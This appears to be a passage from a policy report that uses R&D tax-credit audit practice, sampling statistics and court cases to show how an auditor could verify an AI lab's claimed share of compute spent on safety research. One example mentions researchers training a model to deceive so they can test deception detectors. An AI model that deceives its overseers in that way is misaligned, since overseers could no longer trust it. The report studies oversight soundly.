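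The company must submit the form to HMRC no later than the day it files its tax return, according to HMRC's *Submit detailed information before you claim Research and Development (R&D) tax relief*. Otherwise, HMRC removes the claim from the return. The company must also name its main senior contact for R&D, as ICAEW's *Research and development claims to require a detailed information form* (2023) explains. Naming a contact is a sensible check on claims that an outside agent has prepared, and it takes little effort, because HMRC then knows whom to ask about the work.

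The form's weakness is that the company can write all of it after the research is over. HMRC has not said how much detail it expects per project, according to ICAEW's *HMRC guidance on handling R and D tax relief claims*, so a competent adviser can adapt the same few paragraphs for one client after another. Within six months of the end of the period, new claimants must also notify HMRC that they plan to claim. This creates an earlier dated record, but HMRC asks only for a summary of the planned activities, with no evidence.

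The number of British claims fell by 17% in 2024–25, and the number from small and medium-sized companies fell by nearly 20% (Ingham, 2026, *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent*). The total relief claimed rose by 5%, to £8.2 billion, so the claims that disappeared were probably small. Some of the companies that dropped out may have had no real research to describe, and others may have found the paperwork too much for a small benefit. Relief rates and enforcement changed over the same period, so these totals can't show how the form affected error rates.

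### Approval before the work

In the Netherlands, a government agency decides whether the work qualifies before the research starts. Under the WBSO, the main Dutch R&D tax scheme, an employer describes its planned projects and expected hours, and the agency decides how many hours to allow. The employer then pays less payroll tax. During the project, it must record each employee's R&D hours by day and project within ten working days of the work. It must also keep documents showing the project's nature and progress. After the year ends, it reports the hours actually worked, and the agency can reduce the relief if they fall short of the hours it allowed.

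Advance approval settles whether a project counts as research while both sides can still act on the answer. A company that learns in January that its project is routine engineering can change its plans, but one that learns it from an examiner three years later can only repay the money. The plan also records the company's stated purpose before the result is known. The drawback is that officials must read every application, including those for projects that a tax office would never have audited, and companies must predict work that is inherently unpredictable. Approval also doesn't show what people then did. An employee can wait until the last permitted day to enter eight hours of research for every day of the fortnight, and that record would be on time but might be worthless as evidence.

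Canada relies more on expert reviewers. Its tax agency employs people with scientific and engineering training to judge whether the work qualifies, while financial reviewers check the costs. A claimant describes each project within tight word limits and says what kinds of evidence it has, such as test records or design documents. A technical reviewer can then visit, read the evidence and question the researchers.

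A template narrative is much less likely to survive expert review, because an expert can ask a follow-up question that the template's author never considered. But expert reviewers are expensive and scarce, and they can be wrong about a specialism next to their own. Canada announced in its 2025 budget that, from April 2026, companies could also seek technical approval before spending the money.

Britain is piloting a narrower service, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*. A company can ask HMRC up to two questions about a single project, such as whether it meets the definition of R&D. The service is free and voluntary, and the company must still submit the additional information form with its claim.

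### Unannounced visits

The US Defense Department pays an agreed price on some contracts and reimburses the contractor's costs on others. A contractor with both kinds gains by charging hours worked on the first kind to the second. The hours are real and the employee has been paid, so the payroll totals look correct. An auditor can check a steel purchase against the supplier's invoice, but the only record of what an hour of work was for is the contractor's own.

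The Defense Contract Audit Agency therefore expects contractors to have employees enter their own time every day, charge it to the right contract, and leave the original entry visible when they correct it. A supervisor has to approve the timesheets. The agency's auditors also make unannounced visits, called floor checks, where they confirm that selected employees are at work, ask what they are doing, and compare the answers with the timesheets and job descriptions.

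A floor check can catch an employee who doesn't exist, a timesheet filled in ahead of time or left blank until Friday, and work charged to the wrong contract. No other method here compares the record directly with the activity, and none is harder to pass with well-written documents. But it covers only the people and the day the auditors chose, and employees may have learned which contract they are supposed to name. It also requires every employee to spend a few minutes a day on timesheets, which contractors accept because the government is paying the bill and can sue over false charges.

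To check a lab's safety share, an auditor could pick a job running on the lab's chips that morning, ask the researcher responsible what it was for, and compare the answer with the job's label. This would catch careless labelling fairly well, but it would work less well against a lab that had told its staff what to say, unless the auditor also examined what the job was doing.

### Why universities got a looser rule

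Federal grants often pay part of a professor's salary, and the government wants the professor to spend that share of their working time on the grant. For decades, its cost rules for universities, Circular A-21, required confirmation after the fact of how people had divided their effort. Many universities used effort reports for this. Typically, once a term, a professor or someone else able to verify the work signed a form giving the percentage of the professor's effort that had gone to each grant, to teaching and to everything else.

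These reports sometimes exposed abuse or gave prosecutors useful evidence. In 2008 Yale paid $7.6 million to settle allegations that included researchers charging all of their summer effort to federal grants while doing significant unrelated work. But the reports were poor routine evidence. The form often arrived with the payroll percentages already filled in, and a professor who signed it months later was mostly confirming that they looked about right.

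The circular asked for percentages even though it acknowledged that teaching, research and administration are often so intermingled in academic work that nobody can separate them precisely.

New federal guidance took effect at the end of 2014 and dropped the detailed methods. Universities must still have records that accurately reflect the work, but they can rely on internal controls that give reasonable assurance that the records are accurate. They may charge salaries from budget estimates during the year if they correct any significant differences afterwards. The government wanted to cut paperwork and to judge universities by whether their controls worked. Researchers had complained for years about administration, which respondents to a 2012 survey of grant holders estimated took about 42% of their research time, although effort reports were only one of many causes.

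Some universities now ask the lead researcher on each grant to confirm, usually once a year, that the salaries charged to it were reasonable for the work done. Four universities tested this approach before the rule changed. The lead researcher signs one statement about a project they know well, which is cheaper than collecting forms from everyone and may well be more accurate. The method is weaker for someone who splits their time between two grants, because neither lead researcher sees all of that person's work.

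AI researchers doing dual-purpose work are in much the same position as the professors. If a lab asked them each quarter what percentage of an experiment had been for safety, they would probably give a number close to any figure suggested on the form. A statement of purpose written before the experiment would be easier to give honestly and to check against what the researchers then did.

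## How do auditors judge thousands of projects from a sample?

To decide whether one project was research, an examiner may need to read its documents and interview the people who ran it. A large company can have thousands of projects, so auditors examine a small sample and infer the results for the rest. This works only if they choose the sample properly.

### From a few items to all of them

The population is everything the auditor wants to reach a conclusion about, such as all the projects in a claim. The sampling unit is the kind of item the auditor picks, such as a project, an invoice or an employee. Extrapolation uses the result from the sample to estimate the result for the population. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of companies listed in the United States, gives a simple example. An auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements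 totaling $3,000 in those 50 items. The sample is a twentieth of the list, so the auditor estimates a total overstatement of $60,000.

This estimate is useful only if the 50 items resemble the other 950. Random selection is the best protection, because nobody's preferences affect the choice. It also lets the auditor calculate how far off the estimate might be by chance.

Research projects vary enormously in size, and a simple random sample could easily miss the few that account for most of the money. Auditors deal with this by stratification, which means dividing the population into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. They check every item in the group of largest ones. In the IRS's *Use of Sampling Methodologies in Research Credit Cases*, a directive to examiners, the agency works through a claim for 240 software projects:

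| Cost of project | Projects | Examined |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | 4 | 4 |
| $1 million to $3 million | 25 | 25 |
| $250,000 to $1 million | 130 | 30 |
| Under $250,000 | 81 | 30 |
| Total | 240 | 89 |

The examiner extrapolates from each sample of 30 only to its own group, and doesn't extrapolate from the 29 large projects. Companies often propose that the IRS review only the largest projects and apply the result to the others. The directive rejects this because large projects are more likely to qualify and usually have better documentation. If the examiner reviewed only the large projects, the IRS would have no legal basis for disallowing any of the small ones. Sampling may save no effort when there are fewer than about 50 units.

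An examiner can also sample people to test an estimate that would be hard to check directly for a whole department. In the directive's example, the head of a department of 400 estimates that half of its $20 million wage bill went to research, but can't say who worked on what. The examiner picks 30 employees at random, finds out which projects they worked on and how much of each person's time was research, and arrives at an average of 10%. The allowable cost falls from $10 million to $2 million plus an allowance for sampling error.

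A third option suits compute particularly well. *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the sampling standard of Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, lets auditors treat each pound in a balance as a sampling unit, pick pounds at random, and examine the invoices that contain them. An invoice for £10,000 is then 100 times as likely to be picked as one for £100. An auditor could pick GPU-hours the same way and examine the jobs that used them.

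### When a company may use its best estimate

A company can also use a sample to calculate its own claim, under conditions set out in the IRS's procedural guidance, *Rev. Proc. 2011-42* (2011). Before drawing the sample, the company must write a plan that defines the population and reconciles it to the tax return. The company must select items at random, either from the whole population or within strata. It must record the seed, the starting number from which software generates the random selection, so that someone else can repeat the draw. It must also number the items independently of the random numbers, so that no one can put a favoured project where they know the selection will fall.

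The sample produces a point estimate, the single most likely figure, and a standard error, which measures how much estimates typically vary from sample to sample. Multiplying the standard error by 1.645 gives the margin for a one-sided 95% confidence limit. A company estimating its research costs subtracts this margin from the point estimate to get the limit. If it drew many samples and calculated a limit from each, about 5% of the limits would exceed the true total.

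The company must normally claim the less favourable figure, the limit, but the IRS relaxes this for precise samples. It divides the margin by the estimate to get the relative precision. At 10% or less, the company may use the point estimate. Between 10% and 15%, it uses a figure in between:

amount claimed = point estimate − (relative precision − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 × (point estimate − limit)

For a company whose point estimate is $10 million, the rule works out as follows.

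| Relative precision | 95% limit | Amount it may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $9.2 million | $10 million |
| 12% | $8.8 million | $9.52 million |
| 20% | $8 million | $8 million |

The test is stricter when a company starts from a recorded total and uses a sample to estimate how much to remove. Suppose the company has recorded $10 million, and the sample suggests removing $1 million, give or take $300,000. The IRS compares the margin with the $1 million correction, so the relative precision is 30%. Companies whose records are nearly right tend to do badly on this measure, because their samples contain few errors, which makes the correction hard to estimate precisely.

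A separate rule applies when each sampled item gets only a yes or no answer, such as whether a label is correct. The company may use the point estimate if the relative precision is 10% or better for both the yes and the no answers, or if it drew at least 300 items at random.

Even when a sample meets these statistical conditions, the IRS can dispute the company's judgement on any sampled project. If it finds a fatal flaw in the sampling method, it considers only the items the company actually examined. Under the IRS's *Sampling Methodologies* (2005), a chapter of its audit guide, examiners may also ask for records of projects outside the sample. According to *Decoding the New IRS Form 6765* (Hainly, Moore and colleagues, 2025), a company that samples must still report details of its largest components in Section G, including any outside the sample.

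When the IRS draws the sample, it resolves the sampling uncertainty in the company's favor. *Managing tax audits using sampling techniques* (The Tax Adviser, 2023), by two advisers at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, gives the example of an estimated adjustment of $2 million, plus or minus 30%, which the IRS would reduce to $1.4 million. The uncertainty counts against whichever side relies on the sample, which is fair and gives that side a reason to draw a larger one.

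### A tolerance set before the test

A financial auditor starts by deciding how much error would be acceptable. This amount, the tolerable misstatement, has to be small enough that, combined with any other errors, it would not make the accounts misleading. The auditor then checks a sample, extrapolates the errors found to the whole balance, and considers whether the true error might exceed the tolerance. In the PCAOB's example, the tolerance on a $1 million balance is $50,000. A projected error of $10,000 is reassuring, but one close to $50,000 may not be, because the true error could easily exceed the tolerance.

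The same reasoning applies when an auditor tests whether staff follow a procedure, such as getting approval for each payment. If the tolerable failure rate is 5% and the auditor finds no failures in 60 payments, the PCAOB accepts that the true rate is probably below 5%. A true rate of 5% would produce no failures in a sample of 60 only about 4.6% of the time. If the auditor finds two failures, the observed rate of 3.3% is still below 5%, but the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too high.

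The IRS's procedure produces a number, reduced to allow for uncertainty, that the company can put on its return. A financial auditor instead judges whether the company's own number is close enough and, if so, leaves it unchanged. Financial auditors may also select a sample without using probability theory, provided it is representative, but the IRS rejects such samples as support for a return.

### Test projects chosen by agreement

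Auditors sometimes use a judgment sample, in which the IRS or the company picks the projects, each picks half, or an expert selects a few that look typical. This costs less than a statistical sample, but the IRS can't apply the results to unexamined projects unless the company agrees, generally in a binding closing agreement. Without one, examiners can adjust only the items they looked at, according to the IRS's *FDAP Payments* (2025), a guide to auditing tax withheld on payments to foreigners.

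When there are few projects, it can make sense for the two sides to agree on how to sample them. In one case, an IRS computer audit specialist advised that there were too few projects for a statistical sample, so the company and the IRS agreed on a non-statistical one to reduce work for both. In *Norwest*, a dispute over a bank's software, the parties agreed that the court's findings on 8 projects would decide the outcome for all 67, with each of the 8 weighted equally regardless of size.

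A judgment sample has no calculable margin of error, and the result depends on who chose it. The Tax Adviser article gives the example of an auditor who picks 5 of 10 transactions from an area known for problems. The average taxable amount among them is $3,000, which extrapolates to $30,000, but the true total is $17,000. Letting each side choose half the sample doesn't solve the problem, because two biased choices don't necessarily cancel out. In the article's example of that method, extrapolation produces a $500,000 adjustment even though the company's original claim was exactly right.

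A lab that could nominate its own test projects would presumably offer its best-known safety work, with published papers and careful notes, much as a company would offer its largest research projects. Courts have refused companies' requests to limit disputes to a few projects the companies chose. The Tax Adviser's *Tax Court declines to limit discovery for sampled research credit claims* defends the refusals on statistical grounds, though it was written by advisers to companies that claim the credit. Agreed test cases are better suited to settling what a rule means. If a lab and its auditor disagreed about whether a certain kind of experiment was safety work, three well-chosen examples would help more than 300 random ones.

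### Testing a 6% safety share

Suppose a lab's compute ledger, its database of every job, lists 1,000,000 GPU-hours of research. The lab has labelled 60,000 of them as safety, so it claims a safety share of 6%. An auditor numbers those 60,000 GPU-hours, draws 200 at random, and looks up the job that used each one. For each job, the auditor reads the code and notes, questions the researcher, and decides whether the label is right. If the auditor draws two GPU-hours from the same job, that job counts twice. Suppose the auditor finds that 20 of the 200 sampled GPU-hours went to capability research.

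1. The estimated error rate is 20 ÷ 200 = 10%.
2. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points.
3. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 10% + 1.645 × 2.1, or about 13.5%.
4. By the point estimate, 90% of the 60,000 hours are safety work. That is 54,000 hours, a share of 5.4%.
5. By the cautious limit, 86.5% are safety work. That is about 51,900 hours, a share of 5.2%.

The mislabelled hours are still research, so the total stays at 1,000,000. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes with the same 10% error rate.

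| Draws | Errors | Standard error | Upper limit on error | Share by point estimate | Share by cautious limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 4.7 points | 17.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 20 | 2.1 points | 13.5% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 800 | 80 | 1.1 points | 11.7% | 5.4% | 5.3% |

The sample an auditor needs barely depends on the size of the ledger, but it grows quickly with the precision required. The *Statistical Sampling Procedures Document* (2023) of the Multistate Tax Commission, a body through which US states cooperate on tax, gives the rule of thumb that doubling the precision takes four times the sample. Here, going from 40 draws to 200 adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the share the lab can support, and going from 200 to 800 adds about another tenth of a point. In the reference case from Gan's model, the choice of definition and total moved the share from 5% to 18%. A few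 hundred draws are probably enough, and any further effort should go into the definition.

These limits rely on the normal distribution, which is slightly too generous when the error rate is small. For an unstratified sample with an error rate this low, the IRS requires an exact method, such as one based on the binomial distribution. That raises the upper limits to about 14.2% for 200 draws and 21.4% for 40, and lowers the cautious shares to about 5.1% and 4.7%.

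Under the IRS's rules, the lab couldn't claim 5.4% from 200 draws. Its margin of 3.5 points is 35% of the estimated error rate, and the rules permit only 10%, which would take about 2,400 draws. But under the alternative condition, the lab could use the point estimate after only 300 draws, even though the upper limit would still be about 13%. A certificate could avoid this rather abrupt threshold by publishing both the point estimate and the upper limit.

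The share also depends on who relies on the sample. If the lab uses it to support its own claim, the cautious share is 5.2%. If a regulator uses the same sample to challenge the 6% and gives the lab the benefit of the doubt, as the IRS would, it applies the lower limit on the error rate, 6.5%, and the share becomes 5.6%. With 40 draws the regulator could prove even less, and the share would be 5.9%. A lab would therefore prefer a small sample under that rule, so a certifier would do better to put the burden of proof on the lab.

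A financial auditor would instead test the same data against a tolerance set in advance. Suppose the tolerance is an error of one percentage point in the published share, or 10,000 GPU-hours, which is 16.7% of the safety pile. The sample of 200 passes because its upper limit is below 16.7%, but the sample of 40 fails, although both found the same error rate. A tolerance of 5% of the whole ledger, or 50,000 GPU-hours, would equal more than four fifths of the pile.

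Some of the selected jobs may have no record of their purpose. If an auditor can't check an item by the planned method or a suitable alternative, the FRC requires the auditor to treat it as an error. So 12 wrong labels and 8 jobs that nobody can explain would also make 20 errors. The IRS is more lenient when it audits tax withheld on payments to foreigners. It gives the company 60 days to fix the paperwork for sampled items and extrapolates only from the errors that remain. In the IRS example, 50 of 100 sampled forms are faulty, the company fixes 30, and the agency extrapolates from the remaining 20, although nobody has tried to fix the 9,900 forms outside the sample. This may be reasonable if the tax was right and only a document was missing. It would be a poor rule for a safety share, because a lab that knew which 200 jobs the auditor had drawn could write convincing explanations for them.

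### What the sample misses

The auditor sampled only jobs listed in the ledger, so no number of draws could reveal compute missing from it. If the lab had run another 200,000 GPU-hours of capability research on machines outside its logging system, the true total would be 1,200,000 and the share by the point estimate would be 4.5%. The auditor would still find 20 errors in 200 draws. The PCAOB warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones and have to select from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales.

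IRS examiners use payroll records for a similar check. If a company's claim assumes $10 million of wages but its payroll data add up to $9 million, the examiner corrects the claim before considering whether any of the work was research. For a lab, the equivalent would be a total for its chips from a source other than the ledger.

The sample also leaves out the 940,000 hours that the lab didn't label as safety. Let *a* be the fraction of the safety pile that is wrongly labelled and *b* the fraction of the other pile that is really safety work. Then:

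true safety share = [60,000 × (1 − *a*) + 940,000 × *b*] ÷ 1,000,000

Sampling the safety pile gives an estimate of *a* only. Because *b* can't be negative, ignoring it can only understate the share. If 1% of the other pile were safety work, the point estimate of the share would be 6.3%, above the published figure. An auditor checking whether the lab has exaggerated can therefore ignore *b* and certify that the share is at least 5.2%, as long as the total is right. Getting the best estimate of the share requires sampling both piles.

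A lab could also raise its safety share without changing its safety projects, by labelling other research as customer service. Relabelling 100,000 GPU-hours of capability research would cut the research total to 900,000 GPU-hours and raise the published share to 6.7%. To catch this, the auditor would have to sample the customer-service records as well.

The result also applies only to the period sampled. Under the IRS directive, examiners should not extrapolate from a sampled year to an unsampled one, even when the company argues that its projects are much the same. If a claim covers several years, examiners can put all the projects into one population and sample from that. An audit of Anthropic's week in July would not support a reliable estimate for August, but an audit that drew 200 GPU-hours from the whole year would cost about the same and cover every month.

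### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen propose limiting capability research, with 15% as their example, and shifting compute towards serving customers and safety research. A lab under such a cap gains by labelling capability jobs as something else, so an auditor who sampled only the jobs labelled as capability research would miss the hidden ones. The sample has to come from all the compute that the lab did not label as capability research.

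The pile of GPU-hours not labelled as capability research is much larger than the safety pile, so the same rate of labelling error there involves more hours. Suppose a lab uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours and labels 150,000 as capability research, exactly at a 15% cap. The auditor draws 200 GPU-hours from the remaining 850,000 and finds no errors. If 1.5% of that pile were really capability research, the auditor would still have about a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample. That 1.5% is 12,750 GPU-hours, which would raise the lab's share to 16.3%, so the auditor couldn't rule out a breach of more than one percentage point. A clean sample of 200 from a safety pile of 60,000 would leave room for only about 900 mislabelled hours, less than a tenth of a point. To reduce the uncertainty about the cap to half a point, the auditor would need about 510 error-free draws.

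Capability jobs labelled as safety both inflate the safety share and help the lab get under the cap, so an auditor could use the same sample of safety-labelled jobs for both tests. A sensible design would probably treat each label as a stratum and set the number of jobs sampled from each according to which claim the lab is making.

Dean and Larsen accept that a determined effort to evade their basic method would succeed, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If this means six percentage points of all compute, the error would be tolerable for a cap intended to cut capability research from the 64% in their example disclosure to 15%. But all other research in that example gets only 4% of the compute, so the error could exceed the entire amount.

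## What have courts decided when research claims were disputed?

Before an auditor can measure how often a lab's labels are wrong, someone has to decide, item by item, which are right. When a company and the IRS can't agree about a research project, a judge decides. The company can dispute a bill in the U.S. Tax Court before paying it, or pay first and sue for a refund in an ordinary federal court. The losing side can appeal to one of the regional federal courts of appeals, called circuits, whose rulings don't bind each other.

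A company normally has to prove that it qualifies for the credit, and judges read the credit's terms narrowly because they regard any tax credit as a favour from Congress. Companies lost most of the cases below, but that is weak evidence about research claims in general, because the two sides settle many disputes before trial.

### Proving that someone experimented

Siemer Milling, an Illinois flour company, claimed the R&D credit based on a study by its accounting firm. The Tax Court disallowed $122,424 for 2011 and $116,246 for 2012 because every project failed the four-part test, according to RSM's *Tax Court disallows R&D credit for insufficient evidence* (2019). Later judges have cited the case for its standard that experimentation requires "a methodical plan involving a series of trials to test a hypothesis".

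An Indiana shipbuilder failed to meet the same standard in the Seventh Circuit's *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023). It had built 11 vessels of types new to it and claimed a credit of $1.1 million, according to Law360's *Little Sandy Coal Company, Inc v. CIR* (2021). The two sides agreed that a tanker and a dry dock would represent the rest. Witnesses described a "design spiral", in which a change to one part, or to the ship's weight, could force engineers to redesign other parts.

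The company argued that the vessels were mostly new, so most of the work on them must have been experimental. For the tanker, a technician estimated that production workers spent 87% of their time on functions tied to parts that differed from an earlier ship's. The court rejected the argument because the 80% rule applies to activities, not physical parts. A welder can attach a newly designed part in a routine way.

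In *Trinity Industries*, an earlier shipbuilding case, a federal judge in Texas accepted a vessel's novelty as a shortcut to showing that its costs qualified, and allowed the costs of two vessels out of six. Trinity appealed, seeking about $4.5 million over two years instead of the roughly $136,000 the judge had allowed, and the Fifth Circuit (2014) sent part of the case back. The Seventh Circuit refused to accept the shortcut. A lab would be taking a similar shortcut if it counted every job in a project because the project's subject was safety.

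The judges in *Little Sandy* also disagreed about how to calculate the 80%. The Tax Court had used wages. It assumed, in the company's favour, that all $609,276 paid to engineers, managers and draftsmen for the 11 vessels belonged to the tanker and paid for experimentation. But it treated the $2,505,491 paid to the tanker's production workers as the cost of supporting work, which couldn't be experimentation in its own right:

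$609,276 ÷ ($609,276 + $2,505,491) = 19.6%

The Seventh Circuit thought this was wrong in principle. If workers build a model so that engineers can test a design, building it can be part of the experiment. Otherwise the result would depend on the model's cost, and a company would find it harder to pass when developing a car than when developing a plastic fork.

The company lost anyway, because it couldn't show that anyone had used the ships to compare designs. Its tests of the finished vessels mainly checked that they met the customer's specifications. Some parts had gone through several designs and might have qualified on their own, but the company had claimed whole ships and had no adequate records for the parts, so the court couldn't narrow the claim to those parts.

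The dispute over production wages has a close parallel in safety research. Suppose researchers train a model to deceive so they can test ways of detecting deception. The training takes 50,000 GPU-hours and the tests take 500. If only the tests counted, about 1% of the project's compute would be safety work. Under the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, the training also counts if the lab can show that researchers trained the model for the tests and then ran those tests. That seems the better answer, because nobody would have trained the model without the experiment.

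### Timesheets that recorded the wrong thing

In *Phoenix Design Group, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024), the U.S. Tax Court considered research credits claimed by an engineering firm that designed heating, electrical and plumbing systems for hospitals and laboratories. The firm's employees entered their hours by project with a short description of the work, records that many claimants lack. In 2017 the firm hired consultants, who picked out 238 projects that might qualify, and it claimed about $563,000 of credits for 2013 to 2016.

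The two sides chose three projects for trial. Employees had recorded nearly 30,000 hours on them. The result wasn't binding on the other projects, but the judge expected it to help the parties settle them. The parties also agreed that the firm would owe penalties if all three projects failed and none if even one passed. All three failed. The IRS had calculated the penalties at about $92,000, on top of some $462,000 in tax, though the final amounts depended on what happened to the remaining projects.

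The firm's claim failed partly because it couldn't show that its engineers had resolved the kind of uncertainty the law requires. Often the client resolved it, for example by choosing the cooling equipment. In other cases an engineer ran standard calculations on data the firm already had, or chose an option from experience. The judge relied heavily on the U.S. Tax Court's *Mark Betz & Christine Betz* (2023), which concerned 19 pollution-control projects. Under that decision, describing a problem and its solution isn't enough to prove research. A company must also show what its staff did in between.

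The timesheets couldn't fill this gap because engineers had entered descriptions such as "design", "mark-ups" and "SD", and the judge couldn't connect those hours to the problems that witnesses described. So a record made at the time is not enough if it leaves out the fact in dispute. Phoenix used its timesheets to measure employees' performance, and "design" was probably good enough for that purpose. A compute ledger would have the same weakness if it recorded every job's chip time and owner but gave its purpose only as "training" or "eval".

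### When a judge will accept an estimate

Courts don't always insist on exact figures. In *McFerrin*, the government sued the owner of a group of chemical companies to recover a credit it said the IRS had paid by mistake. The government won at trial because the claim lacked support, but the appeals court vacated the decision. It held that if the companies could show they had done qualified research, the trial court should estimate the amount (Journal of Accountancy, 2009). Lawyers call this the Cohan rule, after a 1930 tax case.

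Later judges have applied the rule only to the amount, so a company must prove that it did qualified research before a court will estimate what the research cost. In *Shami* (2014), taxpayers cited *McFerrin* to defend estimates of the time that two executives had spent on research. The judges rejected this argument, partly because the taxpayers had made no effort to explain how the rule applied to them (quoted in Federal Tax Procedure, 2014).

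The shipbuilder's claim for office wages failed for the same reason. Witnesses had called the time estimates "reasonable" and "fair", including one that put 60% of the lead engineer's time on designing and developing the 11 vessels. But the lead engineer also managed payrolls, prepared bids and dealt with clients. Two owner-managers had supervised the work, and the evidence didn't show how much of their time, if any, went to experiments. The draftsmen had only drawn what the engineers designed. The company also hadn't divided the wages among the vessels, so even an accurate estimate of the total wouldn't have shown whether any one ship passed the 80% test.

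For a safety share, the harder task is proving that a job was safety work at all. A lab's meters can record each job's compute quite precisely, so judges' willingness to estimate amounts would rarely help the lab. Judges have been least willing to accept estimates on the equivalent question in R&D cases, which is whether the work was research.

### Chickens, feed recipes and a study that came later

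In *Gary C. George & Robin George* (2026), the U.S. Tax Court allowed part of a large chicken producer's claim for research credits and denied the rest, on evidence of very uneven quality. The owners had claimed the credits for seven trials of feed additives, vaccines and a new genetic line between 2012 and 2014. The claim came from a study by the same consultants that Phoenix had used, and the same judge decided both cases. The IRS argued that the study had relabeled routine data collection as research after the fact.

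The judge went through the trials one by one. The company said it had tested higher doses of one additive and varied the dose of another, but its own feed recipes showed a standard dose of the first and a constant dose of the second, so both claims failed. In the comparison of genetic lines, the company had raised the new line alongside a control group and analysed the slaughter data, and the claim succeeded. These results come from Current Federal Tax Developments' *Which Came First*, which also describes two claims that failed on more particular grounds:

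- The company couldn't show which flocks had received a certain probiotic, and the judge declined to guess.
- Witnesses couldn't say whether trials of a method of giving a vaccine had taken place in 2012 or 2013, and the credit applies year by year.

Another trial, of a drug combination, qualified in 2012 but not in 2013, because the first year's success had removed the uncertainty. A lab that runs the same safety test on every new model would face a similar problem. The first use is clearly research into whether the test works. By the fiftieth, it may be closer to quality control, which could still be safety work but probably isn't safety research. The published definition should state whether the share measures safety work or only safety research.

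The feed recipes were especially good evidence because staff wrote them to feed chickens, not to support a tax claim. A lab's equivalent would be a compute job's settings and output, rather than the written description of its purpose.

The judge allowed about $14.3 million in research expenses over the three years, based on yearly figures in Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Court Upholds Some Research Expenses for Chicken Producer* (2026). But the credit rewards increases in research, so the company also needed figures for 2009 to 2011. It lacked adequate records for those years and estimated the figures using a ratio from later years. The judge rejected this and applied a credit rate of 6% instead of the usual formula, which is based on a 14% rate. That gives a credit of roughly $860,000. A lab claiming that its safety share had doubled would likewise need sound records for the earlier period, which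 may predate its ledger.

The Georges avoided penalties for the years still in dispute because they had relied on their advisers in good faith, and Bloomberg Tax's *Case* (2019) reports a similar finding for Siemer Milling. This is fair to companies that take proper advice, but it also means that an adviser's study can protect a company from penalties when its claim fails. If labs ever faced penalties for false safety shares, the same defence would give them a reason to hire a friendly consultant to decide which compute to label as safety.

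### Costs the company would have paid anyway

In the mid-1990s, Union Carbide, a chemical company, ran research projects at two Louisiana plants while they were making products that it later sold. It claimed the research tax credit for all the supplies used to make those products, not just the extra supplies the research required. The Tax Court rejected this claim, and the Second Circuit upheld that decision in *Union Carbide Corp. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner* (2012).

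The two courts gave different reasons, according to a National Association of Manufacturers (2026) brief that attacks both. The Tax Court noted that the research aimed to improve a manufacturing process, which the law treats as separate from the product it makes. The court assigned raw materials that the company would have bought anyway to the product. The appeal judges thought the statute's phrase "used in the conduct of qualified research" suggested that a company must have bought the supplies for research. But they found the law ambiguous and deferred to the IRS's view that such supplies were only an indirect research cost.

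The association, which filed the brief jointly with the American Chemistry Council, replies that the statute allows "any amount" paid for supplies used in qualified research and makes no exception for ordinary production. It also argues that the Supreme Court has since abandoned or limited both kinds of deference the decision relied on. The second argument is serious, though the association's members would gain from a broader credit. Even in 2012, one of the three appeal judges wrote separately that Congress might well have meant to reward these costs.

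The brief supports J.G. Boswell, a group of farming companies that claimed credits for crop trials. According to Roberson, Donatello and colleagues (2026), in *Research Credit Audits*, the IRS wanted to apply the *Union Carbide* rule to every cost a company would have incurred in normal production. In 2022 the Tax Court refused to extend the rule that far where research aims to improve the product itself. The IRS now argues that Boswell's products are goods such as cotton lint and tomato paste, so research on the plants is only process research. The case went to trial in November 2025 and was still pending in June 2026.

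In *George*, the judge allowed the cost of feed, although the company would have had to feed its chickens even without a trial. He treated the birds in the successful trials as pilot models, raised to resolve uncertainty about developing a better chicken, and the feed as a necessary cost of raising them. As things stand, ordinary production costs can count when a company experiments on its product, but generally don't when it experiments on its process.

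This is probably the most consequential rule in these cases for a safety share, because labs can run safety experiments on models they were training anyway. The lab in the sampling example reported 60,000 safety GPU-hours out of 1,000,000. Suppose another 400,000 of those hours went to training its next commercial model, which safety researchers studied as it trained. The 60,000 hours already include the extra compute their tests needed. If the lab also counted the training run as an input to the safety experiment, its safety share would rise from 6% to 46% with no change in its research.

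A certificate could adopt the *Union Carbide* approach as a formula:

countable safety compute = compute used with the experiment − compute the lab would have used without it

If safety tests made a training run 5% longer, the extra 5% would count. The formula also handles a harder case, similar to the chicken feed. Suppose a lab removes dangerous material from its training data to see whether the resulting model is safer, and then sells that model. The lab would have trained some model for sale anyway, so only the filtering would count, along with any comparison model trained on unfiltered data. The lab could cite *George* to argue that the entire run should count. The narrower rule fits a safety share better, since the reader wants to know how much compute the lab gave up for safety.

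The subtraction depends on a guess about what the lab would have done otherwise, and a binding minimum share would tempt the lab to say it had launched a run for safety reasons. An auditor could check whether the lab had scheduled the run before anyone proposed the experiment, and whether it later sold the model.

If a lab gives half its customers a new version of a model and compares the results, it is running a capability experiment on compute it would have used to serve those customers anyway. Under the formula, almost none of that compute would count towards a cap on capability research. A rule that keeps labs from overstating their safety research would therefore let them understate their capability research, so a certifier would need a broader rule for the cap.

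### Work that a client paid for

The credit excludes research that someone else funds, and a June 2026 decision, *Smith*, applied this rule to an architecture firm whose clients paid for its designs. KPMG (2026) reads the decision as confirming that professional firms face a high bar. But according to Miller & Chevalier, the firm had kept substantial rights in its work on four of the sample projects, and for those the judge left open the possibility of a credit on research costs that exceeded the client's payments.

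The exclusion makes it harder for two companies to claim credit for the same spending. Two organisations could similarly count the same GPU-hours in their safety shares if a lab gave chip time to outside researchers or two labs ran a joint experiment. A rule that only the organisation supplying the chips may count the hours would prevent this.

### Do the courts ask for too much?

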